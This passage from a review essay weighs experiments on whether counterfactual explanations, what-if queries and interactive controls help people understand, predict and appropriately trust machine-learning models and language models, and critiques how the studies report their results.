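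The average understates what people knew at the end, because it covers all 30 reviews, including the first ones, which they judged before they had seen anything. But if they had been learning quickly, it would have been further from 50 per cent. People also spent most of their time trying to lower the classifier's confidence, so that may be what they learned to do.

Participants who had been given the word list got better at lowering BERT's confidence. At test, without the list, they lowered it by 14.3 points more than the control group (95% interval 8.7 to 19.9), and about one in five edits still used a word from the list. With the highlights alone, the gain over the control group was 5.0 points (−0.7 to 10.7), so most of the clear benefit came from the word list.

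The result for the linear classifier is weaker than Arora and colleagues describe in their text. They write that people who had seen its word weights in training cut its confidence by 3.0 points more at test, and call this significant at the 5 per cent level. Their table gives 2.9 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.0, which just includes zero, and marks the difference as significant only at the 10 per cent level. During training, when the highlights were on the screen, the difference was 13.8 points, so most of the advantage disappeared when the highlights were removed.

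The group with the word list was the best at changing BERT's predictions but no better than the control group at guessing them. A person can change a prediction by knowing a few words that reliably count for or against it, but to guess the prediction for a new review, she has to weigh all its words against each other. In the loan example, an applicant could learn from what-if queries that paying off debt always raises her score, which may be all she needs, and still be unable to predict whether the bank would lend to her neighbour.

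### When people prefer an explanation without learning more from it

In the admissions experiment, editing raised both scores and self-rated understanding, but *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding* (Bove, Aigrain and colleagues, 2022) found a gain only in what people thought of the explanation. Eighty people in a Paris laboratory advised a fictional customer on the price of her car insurance. Everyone saw how much each feature raised or lowered the price. Half could also sort the features and open a page for each one that showed the price for other values, such as another make of car, with everything else unchanged. These pages gave precomputed answers to a set of what-if queries about single features.

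On a quiz of 22 statements, people with this extra page averaged 14.7 correct answers and people without it 15.1. The margin of error is a little over one answer, so a large benefit is unlikely. But people with the extra page were significantly more satisfied, at 4.5 compared with 4.1 on a six-point scale.

The extra page had little chance to improve quiz scores. Participants had to say whether a feature affected Marianne's price, in which direction, and whether it would have the same effect for someone else. The basic display already showed the first two. Participants never had to predict the price for a different car, which the extra page was better suited to help with. Written notes on how the model worked and why insurers use each feature helped slightly more than the extra page, raising the average score from 14.3 to 15.5 (*p* = 0.06). The notes also raised satisfaction more.

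Bove and colleagues contrast their results with those of Cheng and colleagues, who they write found better understanding without higher satisfaction. Cheng and colleagues measured trust, which stayed the same, and self-rated understanding, which rose, but they didn't measure satisfaction. A person can be satisfied with an explanation and still distrust the model, so the two studies conflict less than Bove and colleagues suggest. Their results differ mainly on understanding, and their quizzes tested different things.

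In a second experiment, reported in *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, Bove, Lesot and colleagues (2023) told people about a freelance designer whose loan application had failed, and gave them one counterfactual or several. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. An algorithm found 23 versions of the application that the model would have approved, each with at most two changes. The full results are in Bove's thesis, *Designing and evaluating explanation user interfaces for complex Machine Learning systems* (2023).

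The analysis covers 109 people in three groups. People shown one counterfactual answered an average of 4.2 of seven questions correctly, and those shown several answered 5.1, a significant difference. The third group could also sort and filter the counterfactuals and saw a rating of how feasible each change would be, and it averaged 5.0 correct answers.

Participants could answer all seven questions from the one counterfactual that every group saw. The extra examples seem to have helped people grasp what a counterfactual is. Someone who reads only that a shorter loan would have been approved might think the loan was refused because of its length. If she then reads that a different change would also have worked, she can see that each example is only one way to get approval.

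People gained understanding from the content of the explanations, but the buttons made no difference to it. On a longer set of 14 questions, the group with buttons scored 9.7 and the group without them scored 9.8. Satisfaction was low in all three conditions, at 2.1 with one counterfactual, 2.5 with several, and 2.9 with several and the tools. Only the difference between 2.1 and 2.9 was significant. In the abstract of their paper, Bove and colleagues credit the additional examples with raising both understanding and satisfaction, but in the thesis Bove concludes that examples without tools had no demonstrable effect on satisfaction.

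### Advice about better and worse choices

The loan counterfactuals all described a better outcome. An algorithm can also look for the smallest change that would make the outcome worse, as when a bank tells a successful applicant that it would have rejected her if her income had been £3,000 lower. *For Better or Worse* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2023) compared the two kinds of counterfactual in an online game, with 158 players in the final analysis.

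Players fed a group of aliens for 12 rounds. In each round they chose up to six of each of five plants, and a decision tree calculated how many aliens the group gained or lost. Plant 2 helped the group grow only when the player also chose one or two of plant 4, so a player who changed one plant at a time could miss the rule.

After every second round, one group of players saw a slightly different meal that would have given a better result, and another group saw one that would have given a worse result. A third group saw one of each, and the control group saw only its past choices. Players in every group could experiment, since each round showed them the result of the meal they chose.

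Players who learned about better meals were ahead of the control group from the fourth round and ended with more aliens than any other group. Those who saw both kinds of advice came second. Advice about worse meals gave no significant benefit over no advice. Yet the four groups rated the information they received about equally, whereas in the bail experiment people thought more highly of the explanation without doing better.

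Kuhl and colleagues argue that the result reflects a match between the advice and the player's goal, because someone who wants to improve is more motivated by seeing something better. A simpler explanation is that players can copy a better meal in the next round without understanding the rule, whereas a worse meal rules out one choice among thousands. Kuhl and colleagues also point out that growth accumulates, so a lucky discovery early in the game continues to help later.

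After the game, players answered questions about which plants mattered. Those who had seen better meals got 6.6 of 10 answers right, significantly more than the 5.2 for those who had seen worse ones. But the control group, which had received no advice, got 6.7. That score is inflated because the researchers left out people who answered "I do not know", and many in the control group did. Still, the results give little evidence that the best players knew more about the rule than the control group.

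### Predicting a language model's answers

All these models were small by 2026 standards, and none could explain itself in words. Researchers have begun to test whether the explanations that language models give help people predict what the models will answer next. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers.

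The volunteers read a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer to it, then guessed how GPT-4 would answer a related question. In one pair, the first question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second was whether it could outrun a sports car. In the first phase, the volunteers saw only GPT-4's answer to the first question. In the second, they also read its explanation, which was either its step-by-step reasoning or a justification it wrote after answering. The researchers told them to predict GPT-4's answer rather than give their own.

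With explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, and average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations helped people understand the model, but their figures support this only weakly. Each phase had 700 predictions, so the two-point gain in accuracy is 14 more correct predictions, and the margin of error is about 5 points. Confidence rose much more than accuracy, though part of the rise in confidence may come from seeing the questions a second time, since the explanations always came in the later phase.

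The volunteers' notes show how an explanation could help or mislead them. One explanation from GPT-4 mentioned a programme that gives free or cheaper school lunches to eligible children, and a volunteer inferred that GPT-4 would not describe many students as guaranteed lunch. The explanation helped because it contained a criterion that also applied to the next question. In another case, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that it would describe police work as dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that led someone away from a correct guess.

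Volunteers in this experiment couldn't ask GPT-4 the second question themselves. A what-if query would have shown them its answer to that question immediately, but users still need to predict answers to questions they don't have time to try or don't think of trying. It would be useful to know whether ten queries to a language model prepare people for the eleventh question better than ten explanations do, but we can't tell from Hong and Roth's design. Explanations from models later than GPT-4 may also be more informative, or just more persuasive.

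Hong and Roth ran the same test with other language models in place of the volunteers. The models gained far more from the explanations than the volunteers had, about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. On the questions that people had also answered, the language model's guess matched the person's only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The fact that an explanation helps a model is therefore poor evidence that it would help a person.

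Researchers often use models instead of people for these tests, because experiments with people are slow and expensive. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a language model as judge and reports that plainly stating the most influential sentence in a text helped more than fluent explanations did. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026), researchers trained a copy of the model under study to predict the original's output and used the copy's score to estimate how useful explanations would be to people.

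Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models used in place of human participants can score well while barely using the explanations. They asked the models to predict a classifier's labels, such as whether it would call someone a dentist or a surgeon. On several datasets, the models matched more than 70 per cent of the labels without seeing any explanation or example of the classifier's behaviour. They seem to have done the classification themselves, and they often made the same mistakes as the classifier. When the researchers replaced the category names with numbers, the best "explanation" was one that only revealed the names. People can also rely on their own knowledge of the task, so Cheng and colleagues hid the names of some attributes to prevent this.

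### Why a clearer model need not lead to better decisions

The admissions quiz and the bail experiment measured different things, so their seemingly opposite results on interaction may not conflict. Cheng and colleagues tested whether people understood a model. They couldn't check whether people's decisions were correct, because the applicants were invented and had no true outcomes. Liu and colleagues tested whether people judged defendants correctly, but didn't quiz them on what the model would predict for a new defendant. People in the bail experiment may have learned a good deal about the model but had no use for that knowledge when judging defendants.

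A loan officer who could predict her bank's model perfectly could not tell from that alone which of its answers were wrong. She can be more accurate than the model only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she disagrees with it.

A loan officer's understanding of a model becomes useful when she has information that the model lacks. Suppose the model refuses an applicant, and the officer finds by making one edit to his application that it would approve him without his two missed payments. She also knows from a letter in his file that the bank's own error caused the missed payments. She then has a good reason to overrule the model, because the refusal depended on payments that shouldn't count against him. People in the bail experiment had no such additional information.

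In an earlier experiment on property prices, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people could predict a model and correct its mistakes. According to Arora and colleagues' summary, people could predict a linear model that used two features, but not one that used eight. They couldn't correct the mistakes of either model, even the one they could predict.

The alien game is different because the decision tree determined how many aliens there were, which was the result players cared about. Its output therefore couldn't be wrong, and anyone who learned how the tree worked, or copied a meal it rated highly, was bound to do better. A loan applicant is in much the same position, since a change that gets her approved is useful to her even if the model is wrong about her chances of repaying. What-if queries could therefore be more useful to applicants than to the officials who judge them,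 though most of the experiments on decisions put people in the official's place.

Partial understanding can also do harm. People with the best admissions interface still missed more than a third of the questions, and GPT-4's explanations raised people's confidence far more than their accuracy. An officer who partly understands a model may overrule it because she misread a pattern, or accept a wrong answer because she can see how the model reached it. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to measure both how well people predict the model and how well those same people choose when to overrule it.

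## Experiments that separate user control from extra information

People who edited the inputs to Cheng and colleagues' admissions model understood it better than people with a static explanation, but they could also see more of what the model did. A more informative static display might have taught people just as much. Kölmel and colleagues object that many comparisons of static and interactive explanations share this problem. Few experiments are designed to separate control from extra information, and their results differ, perhaps because participants controlled different things.

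### Twenty profiles or unlimited edits

Suppose one group sees 20 fixed loan applications with the model's decision on each, much like Cheng and colleagues' static version, and another group can edit an application and query the model without limit. If each query takes ten seconds, a person in the second group sees 60 decisions in ten minutes, three times as many as a person in the first.

A user who chooses her own queries can also learn more than she would from the same number of fixed profiles. Suppose the model approves anyone whose income is above a cut-off somewhere between £0 and £100,000. Twenty applications with evenly spaced incomes narrow the cut-off to a range of just under £5,000. A user who always tests the middle of the remaining range narrows it to about £3,000 in five queries and to less than £800 in seven, because she can use each answer to choose the next query. Real profiles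 would be less informative than the evenly spaced ones, since applicants with similar incomes usually differ in other ways too, and the user can't tell which difference changed the decision.

It's debatable whether this is a flaw in the experiments. Control lets the user get the better information, so a designer might reasonably count that information as a benefit of control. An applicant using a what-if tool has no reason to care whether the control or the information helped her.

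If the benefit comes entirely from seeing well-chosen examples, the bank can print five good ones and spare applicants the search. But if people learn more from running their own tests than from seeing identical tests that someone else ran, the bank has to let applicants do the testing.

### Three ways to set the generator

Kölmel and colleagues gave 64 students on technical or engineering courses half an hour to work out how the six features in an invented dataset depended on one another. The features were named only A to F, so students couldn't rely on what they already knew. A, B and C affected F, the binary outcome, while D and E were related to each other but had no effect on F. A random forest predicted F from the other five features.

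Each student picked one of ten cases and clicked a button to have an algorithm generate ten counterfactuals. Students could generate new sets as often as they liked. The groups differed in who chose the algorithm's settings. Sliders weighted the five input features and could exclude a feature, so that the algorithm left it unchanged.

For the fixed group, the weights stayed equal and the algorithm could change any feature. For the random group, the computer picked new weights at every click, and each feature had a 15 per cent chance of being excluded. The third group set the sliders themselves. The researchers expected the random group to learn the most and be the most satisfied, because it would see varied counterfactuals without working the controls.

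| Measure | Fixed settings | Random settings | User-chosen settings | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding (of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 | None |
| Self-rated understanding (1–7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 | Fixed above user-chosen |
| Confidence (1–7) | 4.55 | 4.19 | 4.00 | None |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 | None |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 | Fixed below the other two |
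| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 | User-chosen above the other two |
| Exploration score | 62.55 | 98.62 | 124.14 | User-chosen above fixed |
| Seconds per case | 65 | 114 | 52 | Groups differed overall |

The understanding score combines three tasks. Students said which features affected F, predicted F for three new cases, and chose the change most likely to reverse the prediction for two others. The published table lists averages as high as 2.45 on the last task, which had only two questions, so the researchers almost certainly swapped the rows for the last two tasks. The totals are unaffected.

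Students who set the sliders explored most. The exploration score is the number of times a student selected a case plus the number of sets of counterfactuals she generated. Kölmel and colleagues also report the ratio of these two numbers, so each can be estimated. Students generated very roughly 30 sets each with fixed settings, 70 with random ones and 75 with their own. The slider group therefore looked at more than twice as many counterfactuals as the fixed group, but understood the model no better.

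### The cost of the controls

The NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, measured mental demand and frustration. Random settings raised mental demand compared with fixed settings but did not raise frustration. This suggests that counterfactuals take more thought to follow when their settings keep changing, whoever changes them, and that the frustration comes from having to choose the settings.

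Kölmel and colleagues think the students used the sliders partly to simplify the task. Excluding a feature leaves fewer to keep track of, and students excluded features 33 per cent of the time when they had the choice, compared with 14 per cent under random settings.

The lower self-ratings are harder to interpret. The researchers suggest an illusion of explanatory depth in the fixed group, whose members had the least control and rated their understanding highest. But that group scored as well as the others, so there is no evidence that its members were overconfident. The students in the slider group may have underrated themselves because they had struggled. They may also have interpreted the question more broadly. It asked whether they understood how "the application's algorithm" worked, and after half an hour of adjusting the generator, they could easily have taken that to include the generator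 as well as the model.

Studies of other interfaces also found that controls can be tiring. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), people used four kinds of explanation in a cybersecurity task. Counterfactuals with sliders improved accuracy, but they slowed people down and had the highest workload ratings, significantly higher than a confidence score or a plain-language explanation. The four kinds also differed in content, so the extra work may have come from reading the counterfactuals as much as from using the sliders.

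*Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) tested three interactive mechanisms for explanations of image classifiers with 24 people. Participants found some mechanisms overwhelming, but these also helped them understand the model better. The researchers recommend good default views and limits on what people can adjust, similar to the advice from Kölmel and colleagues.

### What the null result rules out

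With about 21 students in each group, the margin of error on a difference in understanding is about one point out of ten. The slider group scored 0.3 points below the fixed group, so a true benefit of more than about 0.7 points is unlikely. In the admissions experiment, interaction added 1.5 to 1.8 correct answers out of twelve, equivalent to 1.3 to 1.5 points out of ten. Steering the generator is unlikely to help that much, but it could help by half a point, which the slider experiment had little chance of detecting.

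Scores were also high in every group. All three averaged at least 7.4 points, whereas guessing would have given about 4.7 if each of the five features counted as a separate yes-or-no answer. This left room for a large improvement, but the sliders would have added little if students could discover most of the pattern by looking through any set of counterfactuals. The researchers acknowledge that the task was simpler than most real ones.

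A bigger limitation is that the students could steer a search but could not enter a case of their own. Suppose a student suspects that raising A changes the outcome only when B is high. With a what-if tool, she could enter two cases that differ only in B and raise A in each. In this experiment, she would have to choose from ten existing cases, adjust the weights and hope that the algorithm produced a useful comparison. The result is therefore much weaker evidence about editing cases than about steering a search.

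Steering did allow one very useful test, which was to exclude A, B and C. The algorithm could then have changed only D and E, which have no effect on F, so it would probably have found no counterfactual and shown an error message. From that one click, the student could have learned much of the answer about which features mattered. In the random group, the computer would exclude all three in only about one click in 300, so a student who generated 70 sets had roughly a one-in-five chance of seeing this result.

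If many students in the slider group had run this test and understood it, that group should have been best at identifying which features affected F. It had the lowest average score, 3.5 out of 5 compared with 3.9 and 4.0, though the difference was not significant. A decisive test doesn't help users who don't think of it, which supports the researchers' advice to suggest what users might try.

The three groups did not have quite the same information. Kölmel and colleagues describe the interfaces as equivalent in content because everyone could generate unlimited counterfactuals, but students with fixed settings could never see what happened when the algorithm had to leave a feature unchanged. Students with random settings could in principle see anything the slider group saw, so comparing these two groups comes closest to holding information equal. In practice, though, they still saw different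 counterfactuals.

The fixed group had less control and less variety, which makes it more surprising that it did just as well. Extra information didn't help anyone in this experiment, so the experiment can't show that extra information explains the earlier gain on the admissions quiz. To show that, researchers would have to reproduce the gain with unequal information and then make it disappear by giving both groups the same information.

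### Two algorithms in an alien game

In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) compared two algorithms for generating counterfactuals. Players gave both algorithms the same kind of input, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of user control. Kölmel and colleagues nevertheless cite the experiment as showing that counterfactuals with user feedback worked better than counterfactuals without it.

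The experiment adapted the alien-feeding game from *For Better or Worse*. Players looked after one alien on each of three planets and tried to find a healthy diet of five plants within a budget. They chose how many leaves of each plant an algorithm could use, and it searched for a healthier diet within those limits. If a player's choices didn't lead to a better diet, a help button appeared with suggestions. A linear model, logistic regression, classified diets as healthy or unhealthy.

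One group got suggestions from UFCE, an algorithm that some of the same researchers had developed. It searches for the closest workable diet that changes one, two or three plants. Another group got suggestions from DiCE, a widely available algorithm that Kölmel and colleagues also adapted for their generator. DiCE is designed to produce counterfactuals that are close to the original but different from one another. The control group had neither suggestions nor a help button.

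The researchers collected data from 101 people and analysed 70, of whom 24 were in the control group, 20 used UFCE and 26 used DiCE. Players with UFCE scored significantly higher in the game than those with DiCE, who scored significantly higher than the control group. Both groups with suggestions were better than the control group at saying which plants mattered.

Suffian and colleagues describe their findings as support for explanations driven by user feedback, but neither of their comparisons isolates the effect of user control. Players with UFCE and players with DiCE had the same control but used different algorithms. Players in the control group received no suggestions, so their lower scores could be due to missing information. Testing the effect of user control would have required a group that received UFCE's suggestions without setting any limits.

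The results are more informative about the quality of the suggestions. Players with DiCE changed the two plants that had no effect more often than players with UFCE did, so UFCE may have directed people to more useful changes. But the two groups were about equally good at saying which plants mattered, so the UFCE group may have scored higher by following better suggestions, without understanding the rule any better.

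The two groups' opinions also differed less than the researchers imply in their summary. Players with UFCE said they found its suggestions more actionable, used them more, felt more confident in them and felt safer relying on them. But the researchers compared the two algorithms on 16 survey questions, and none of these four differences would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for that many comparisons. All three groups, including the one without explanations, trusted the system as a whole about equally.

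The researchers' quality checks removed ten of the DiCE group's 36 players, more than from the other two groups combined, mostly for failing an attention check. This probably doesn't explain UFCE's lead, since removing inattentive players should have raised the DiCE group's average. But the groups were too small to estimate the size of the lead precisely.

### Operators who chose what to read

An older experiment comes closer to equal information, although its users controlled only what they read. Mor Vered and colleagues at the University of Melbourne reported it in the workshop collection *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (Madumal, Singh and colleagues, 2018). Thirty-six students acted as operators who used unmanned vehicles to monitor sites on land and at sea. An AI planner recommended two plans, and the operator chose the better one or rejected both.

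The planner's explanation had three levels: the facts as the planner perceived them, its inferences from those facts, and its predictions with their uncertainty. In one version of the experiment, operators had to go through the levels in a fixed order. In the other, they could open whichever levels they wanted. Both versions contained the same information, and operators could not change any inputs in either.

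| Measure | Fixed order | Operator's choice | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 50.6% | 55.0% | 0.31 |
| Response time | 65.0 | 55.5 | 0.04 |
| Trust | 3.66 | 4.04 | 0.01 |
| Usability | 2.13 | 2.23 | 0.25 |

Operators who chose what to read responded about 15 per cent faster and trusted the system more, but they were not significantly more accurate. Accuracy varied so much between people that the results are compatible with either a benefit of ten percentage points or none. Usability ratings were almost the same in both versions, and the tables contain no measure of workload apart from time, although the researchers write that people found the system much easier to use and that workload fell.

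The journal article that followed, *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020), similarly found that letting operators request information improved their trust while maintaining, "and at times improving", performance and usability.

So control can improve people's attitude to a system even when it gives them no additional information. Kölmel and colleagues found no such effect on satisfaction. The results may differ because the operators could skip whatever they didn't need, which saved them time, whereas the students had to set five sliders before they could see anything new. It's also possible that control only spared the operators the annoyance of having to read everything.

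### Watching someone else's tests

Psychologists use a stricter method, the yoked design, to separate control from information. Each person who chooses what to test has a partner who watches the same tests and results without choosing anything. Both see the same evidence, so if the one who chose learns more, the reason must be something about choosing.

*When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning* (MacDonald and Frank, 2016) used such a design on a task that closely resembles a series of what-if queries. Participants changed the size and angle of a drawn television antenna and saw which of two channels it received. The rule depended only on size or only on angle for some participants, and on a combination of the two for others. After every 16 training examples, participants classified new antennas without help.

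People who designed their own antennas classified new ones more accurately than people who saw random examples. They were also more accurate than their yoked partners, who had seen the same antennas, so control improved learning even when the information was identical. The experiment repeated one from *Is it better to select or to receive* (Markant and Gureckis, 2014), which found no advantage to choosing the examples when the rule combined size and angle. MacDonald and Frank, however, found an advantage for both kinds of rule.

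Markant and Gureckis explain the advantage by arguing that a query is most useful to the person who thought of it, because it fits that person's own hypothesis. For example, a loan applicant who thinks the income cut-off is around £42,000 can settle her question by trying exactly that figure. Someone watching her may be wondering about debt, and learns little from the same result. Another possible reason, which Gureckis and Markant (2012) suggest in *Self-Directed Learning*, is that choosing what to see may help people remember it.

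The antenna task is much easier to explore than most predictive models because it has only two inputs and a picture that changes as the user drags the mouse. It also involves no AI advice, so it provides no evidence about decisions. Still, it is a good reason not to treat Kölmel and colleagues' result as conclusive. Control may help people learn when they can enter their own cases with simple controls, but not when they have to steer an algorithm with five sliders.

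People also have to choose good tests. In the antenna experiments, people who tested antennas close to the boundary between the two channels learned more, though this could partly be because those who understood the rule knew where to test. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) used a machine that switches on for some combinations of four objects, and again paired people who ran tests with people who watched. The researchers conclude that intervening is not enough by itself, and that people also need to adapt their search and rule out hypotheses as they go, especially when several objects are required to switch the machine on. Users face the same kind of problem with a loan model that approves an applicant only after she fixes both her missed payment and her debt.

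Watching examples first can prepare people to test their own. In a second experiment, MacDonald and Frank gave every participant one block of random examples and one block of examples the participant designed, varying the order. People who saw the random examples first improved more and designed more informative antennas than people who designed first. A what-if tool could similarly show a few varied cases before letting users adjust the sliders.

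### An experiment that would settle it

No experiment described here compares people who freely make what-if queries to a predictive model with a yoked group. A study could do this with four groups, all learning about the same model.

| Group | What people see | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Editors | The model's predictions for their own edits | Every edit |
| Watchers | One editor's edits and predictions, in the same order and at the same pace | Nothing |
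| Guided readers | The same number of edits, chosen by the researchers to be informative | Nothing |
| Profile readers | Twenty fixed profiles and their predictions | Nothing |

If the editors learned more than the watchers, control would be helping. If the two groups did equally well and both outperformed the profile readers, the extra information would explain the gain. Guided readers might do best, because the researchers know which edits reveal the most. In that case, designers would do better to choose the queries for people than to give them sliders.

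The model should have interacting features, so that good queries take some thought, and it should make mistakes that an attentive person could notice. Participants would first take a quiz on the model's predictions with the interface switched off, so that they couldn't look up the answers. They would then judge cases with known outcomes while seeing the model's advice. They would also report how useful and how tiring they had found the explanation. Taking all three measures from the same participants would show whether control improves their understanding, their decisions or only their opinion of the tool.

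The groups would have to be much larger than in most of these studies. If quiz scores varied as much as they did in Kölmel and colleagues' experiment, detecting a difference of half a point out of ten would take about 150 people per group, or 600 in all.

Watchers might also learn less just because they get bored. To prevent this, watchers and editors could both guess each prediction before seeing it. Half the watchers could read a short note from the editor on what each edit was meant to test. If Markant and Gureckis are right that people learn most from a query when they have in mind the question behind it, these watchers should learn about as much as the editors, and a bank could get much of the benefit of a what-if tool from a few well-explained examples.

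## Trust in questionnaires and trust in choices

More trust in an AI model is an improvement only when the model is good enough to justify it. Few studies of counterfactual explanations measure both how much people say they trust a model and whether they choose to rely on it. In one experiment, people delegated more decisions to a model after seeing ranges of counterfactual values. In another, people who could edit the inputs did not rate the model significantly higher or rely on it significantly more often.

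### What a rating measures

A typical questionnaire, adapted from one by Hoffman and colleagues, has eight statements. People rate how much they agree with each one, for example that they feel confident in the tool, that its outputs are predictable, that it works quickly, or that they can count on it to be correct all the time. The researchers combine the ratings into one score.

A high score on a trust questionnaire can mean several things. Someone who has worked out when a model makes mistakes may find it more predictable and so rate it higher, even if she now relies on it less. Someone who wrongly believes that a model is always correct also rates it higher. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that ratings can be inaccurate because people may misjudge how trustworthy a system is.

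Demonstrated trust is an imperfect measure too, because whether people rely on a model also depends on how good they think they are at the task. A loan officer might believe that a model is right 80 per cent of the time and still decide alone, because she thinks she is right 85 per cent of the time.

Ratings can also be a poor guide to behaviour. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people's trust in an AI system had a correlation of only 0.26 with how often they used its explanations to decide, so trust ratings accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in use. People who trusted the system less turned to the underlying evidence instead, and one wrote that they "had to check what it claimed".

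### More trust with no more accuracy

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 difficult applications, and the model is right about 50 of them. With a static explanation, she accepts 60 per cent of both its right and its wrong predictions. She therefore accepts 30 right predictions and rejects 20 wrong ones, which makes 50 correct decisions. With an interactive explanation, she accepts 80 per cent of both kinds. She now accepts 40 right predictions but rejects only 10 wrong ones, which again makes 50 correct decisions.

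The same rise in trust would have a different effect with a better or worse model.

| Predictions the model gets right (of 100) | Correct decisions if she accepts 60% | Correct decisions if she accepts 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 48 | 44 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 54 | 62 |

She can't tell right predictions from wrong ones in any of these cases. With the best of the three models, she gains eight correct decisions just by deferring to it more often.

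Now suppose a different explanation leads her to accept 80 per cent of the right predictions and only 40 per cent of the wrong ones. With the model that is right half the time, she makes 40 + 30 = 70 correct decisions. Her overall acceptance rate is still 60 per cent, so a researcher who looked only at that rate would miss the improvement. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches how reliable the model is. To measure calibration, they need to record reliance separately for right and wrong predictions, or for good and bad models. The bail experiment separated right from wrong predictions, and on familiar COMPAS defendants, people with interactive explanations followed both about equally often.

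### Ranges instead of single changes

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested whether the form of a counterfactual affects people's willingness to rely on a model. They asked 236 crowdworkers to estimate Dutch house prices with help from a random forest that used ten features. One group saw no explanation, one saw SHAP scores for the features, and one saw a single counterfactual, which described changes to the house that would lower the model's price by €50,000. The last group saw a counterfactual that gave a range of values for each feature instead of a single value. All the displays were static.

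For the first 20 houses, participants saw the model's price and the explanation, then estimated the true price. For the next 20, they saw only the features and had to estimate both the true price and the model's price. For the last 30, they chose whether to let the model estimate the price or do it themselves. Larger errors lowered their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

Only the group with ranges did significantly better than the group without explanations. Their estimates for the first 20 houses were closer to the true price, and they chose the model more often at the end. Ranges reduced the error by about 0.16 standard deviations, single counterfactuals by 0.12 and SHAP scores by 0.10, but the three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. Röber and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they conclude that these "clearly show the superiority" of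 ranges.

The ranges slightly improved participants' price estimates, and the paper describes this as better understanding of the model. But participants could see the model's price, so they could have improved just by staying closer to it. When they had to predict the model's price themselves, the groups did not differ significantly.

Ranges increased demonstrated trust, multiplying a given person's estimated odds of choosing the model by about 54. The estimate may be this large because many people chose the model almost every time or almost never, so it doesn't imply a similarly large change in how often the average person chose it. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features, and every group then chose the model for most houses.

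Relying on the model was usually sensible, since people tended to make larger errors when they estimated prices themselves. But all participants used the same model, so the study could not show whether ranges would also have made them rely more on an inaccurate one. Röber and colleagues say that testing this would require varying the model's accuracy.

### What a range saves the user from testing

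In the earlier example of the bank with the linear loan score, the refused applicant learns from a single counterfactual that an income of £45,000 would have been enough with her one missed payment. She might learn from a range that the bank would approve her at any income from £45,000 to £55,000 with no more than one missed payment.

To check this by editing, she could try the lowest and highest income with zero and one missed payment, which takes four queries. Because the score is linear, she would only need to test the least favourable combination. With five features, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations of lowest and highest values. In a random forest, even if all 32 were approved, some values in between might be rejected. An algorithm that searches for a whole region of acceptable values can do this check for her.

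But she might misread the ends of the range as the bank's cut-offs, when the bank would also approve an income of £60,000. In the house-price experiment, the researchers set the width of the region at 10 per cent of each feature's full span, so its edges depended partly on their choice. An applicant who wants to know exactly where approval begins or ends still needs to edit the inputs or see the formula.

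Ranges also added little or no time. All four groups averaged about 24 or 25 minutes on the experiment, whereas people usually take longer with interactive explanations.

### Explaining how sure a model is

In earlier work, static counterfactuals raised both trust ratings and scores on a test of understanding. In *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2022) explained a linear model's confidence instead of its prediction. They defined confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two possible answers. In one example, the model was 91.5 per cent confident that a divorced or widowed service worker earned less than $50,000. Had the person been married, the model would have made the same prediction with only 43.6 per cent confidence.

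The researchers recruited 180 people, half for a task about income and half for one about whether employees would leave their jobs. In each task, 30 people saw no explanation, 30 saw counterfactuals in a table, and 30 saw a graph of how the model's confidence changed as one feature varied. The graph showed the answers to many single-feature what-if queries at once. Participants had to say which of three people the model would be most confident about.

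Both displays significantly improved answers and trust ratings in both tasks. However, the explanations stayed on screen during the questions and often contained the information needed to answer them, while the control group saw only the inputs and the predicted class. The experiment therefore shows that people could read and apply the explanations, but not that they would remember anything about the model afterwards.

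The higher trust ratings are also hard to interpret. One of the eight trust items was about predictability, which should rise when people can see how confidence changes. Participants answered questions about the model's confidence, not about whether its predictions were right, so they had little basis for judging how much trust it deserved. Le and colleagues didn't test whether people would rely on the model. In the income task, people trusted the model more with the graph than with the table, although they didn't understand it significantly better.

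A later paper, *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023), analyses participants' comments and suggests why single examples can mislead. One participant had to choose between employees with daily rates of 200, 201 and 247. Lower rates made the model more confident that an employee would leave, but the highest-confidence example this participant had seen had a rate of 400, so they chose 247 as the closest match. Others would not answer because the people in the question differed from those in the example. Ranges might help users who treat examples this literally, although these users could still misread the trend beyond the range.

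### Who should judge the mushroom?

Only one of these experiments measured both ratings and choices while varying whether people could edit the inputs. In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026; presented at a conference in 2025) asked 360 people to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Participants first practised on five mushrooms with a chart of SHAP values and the model's predicted probability. About half could change a mushroom's features and see the chart and probability update, while the others saw a fixed version.

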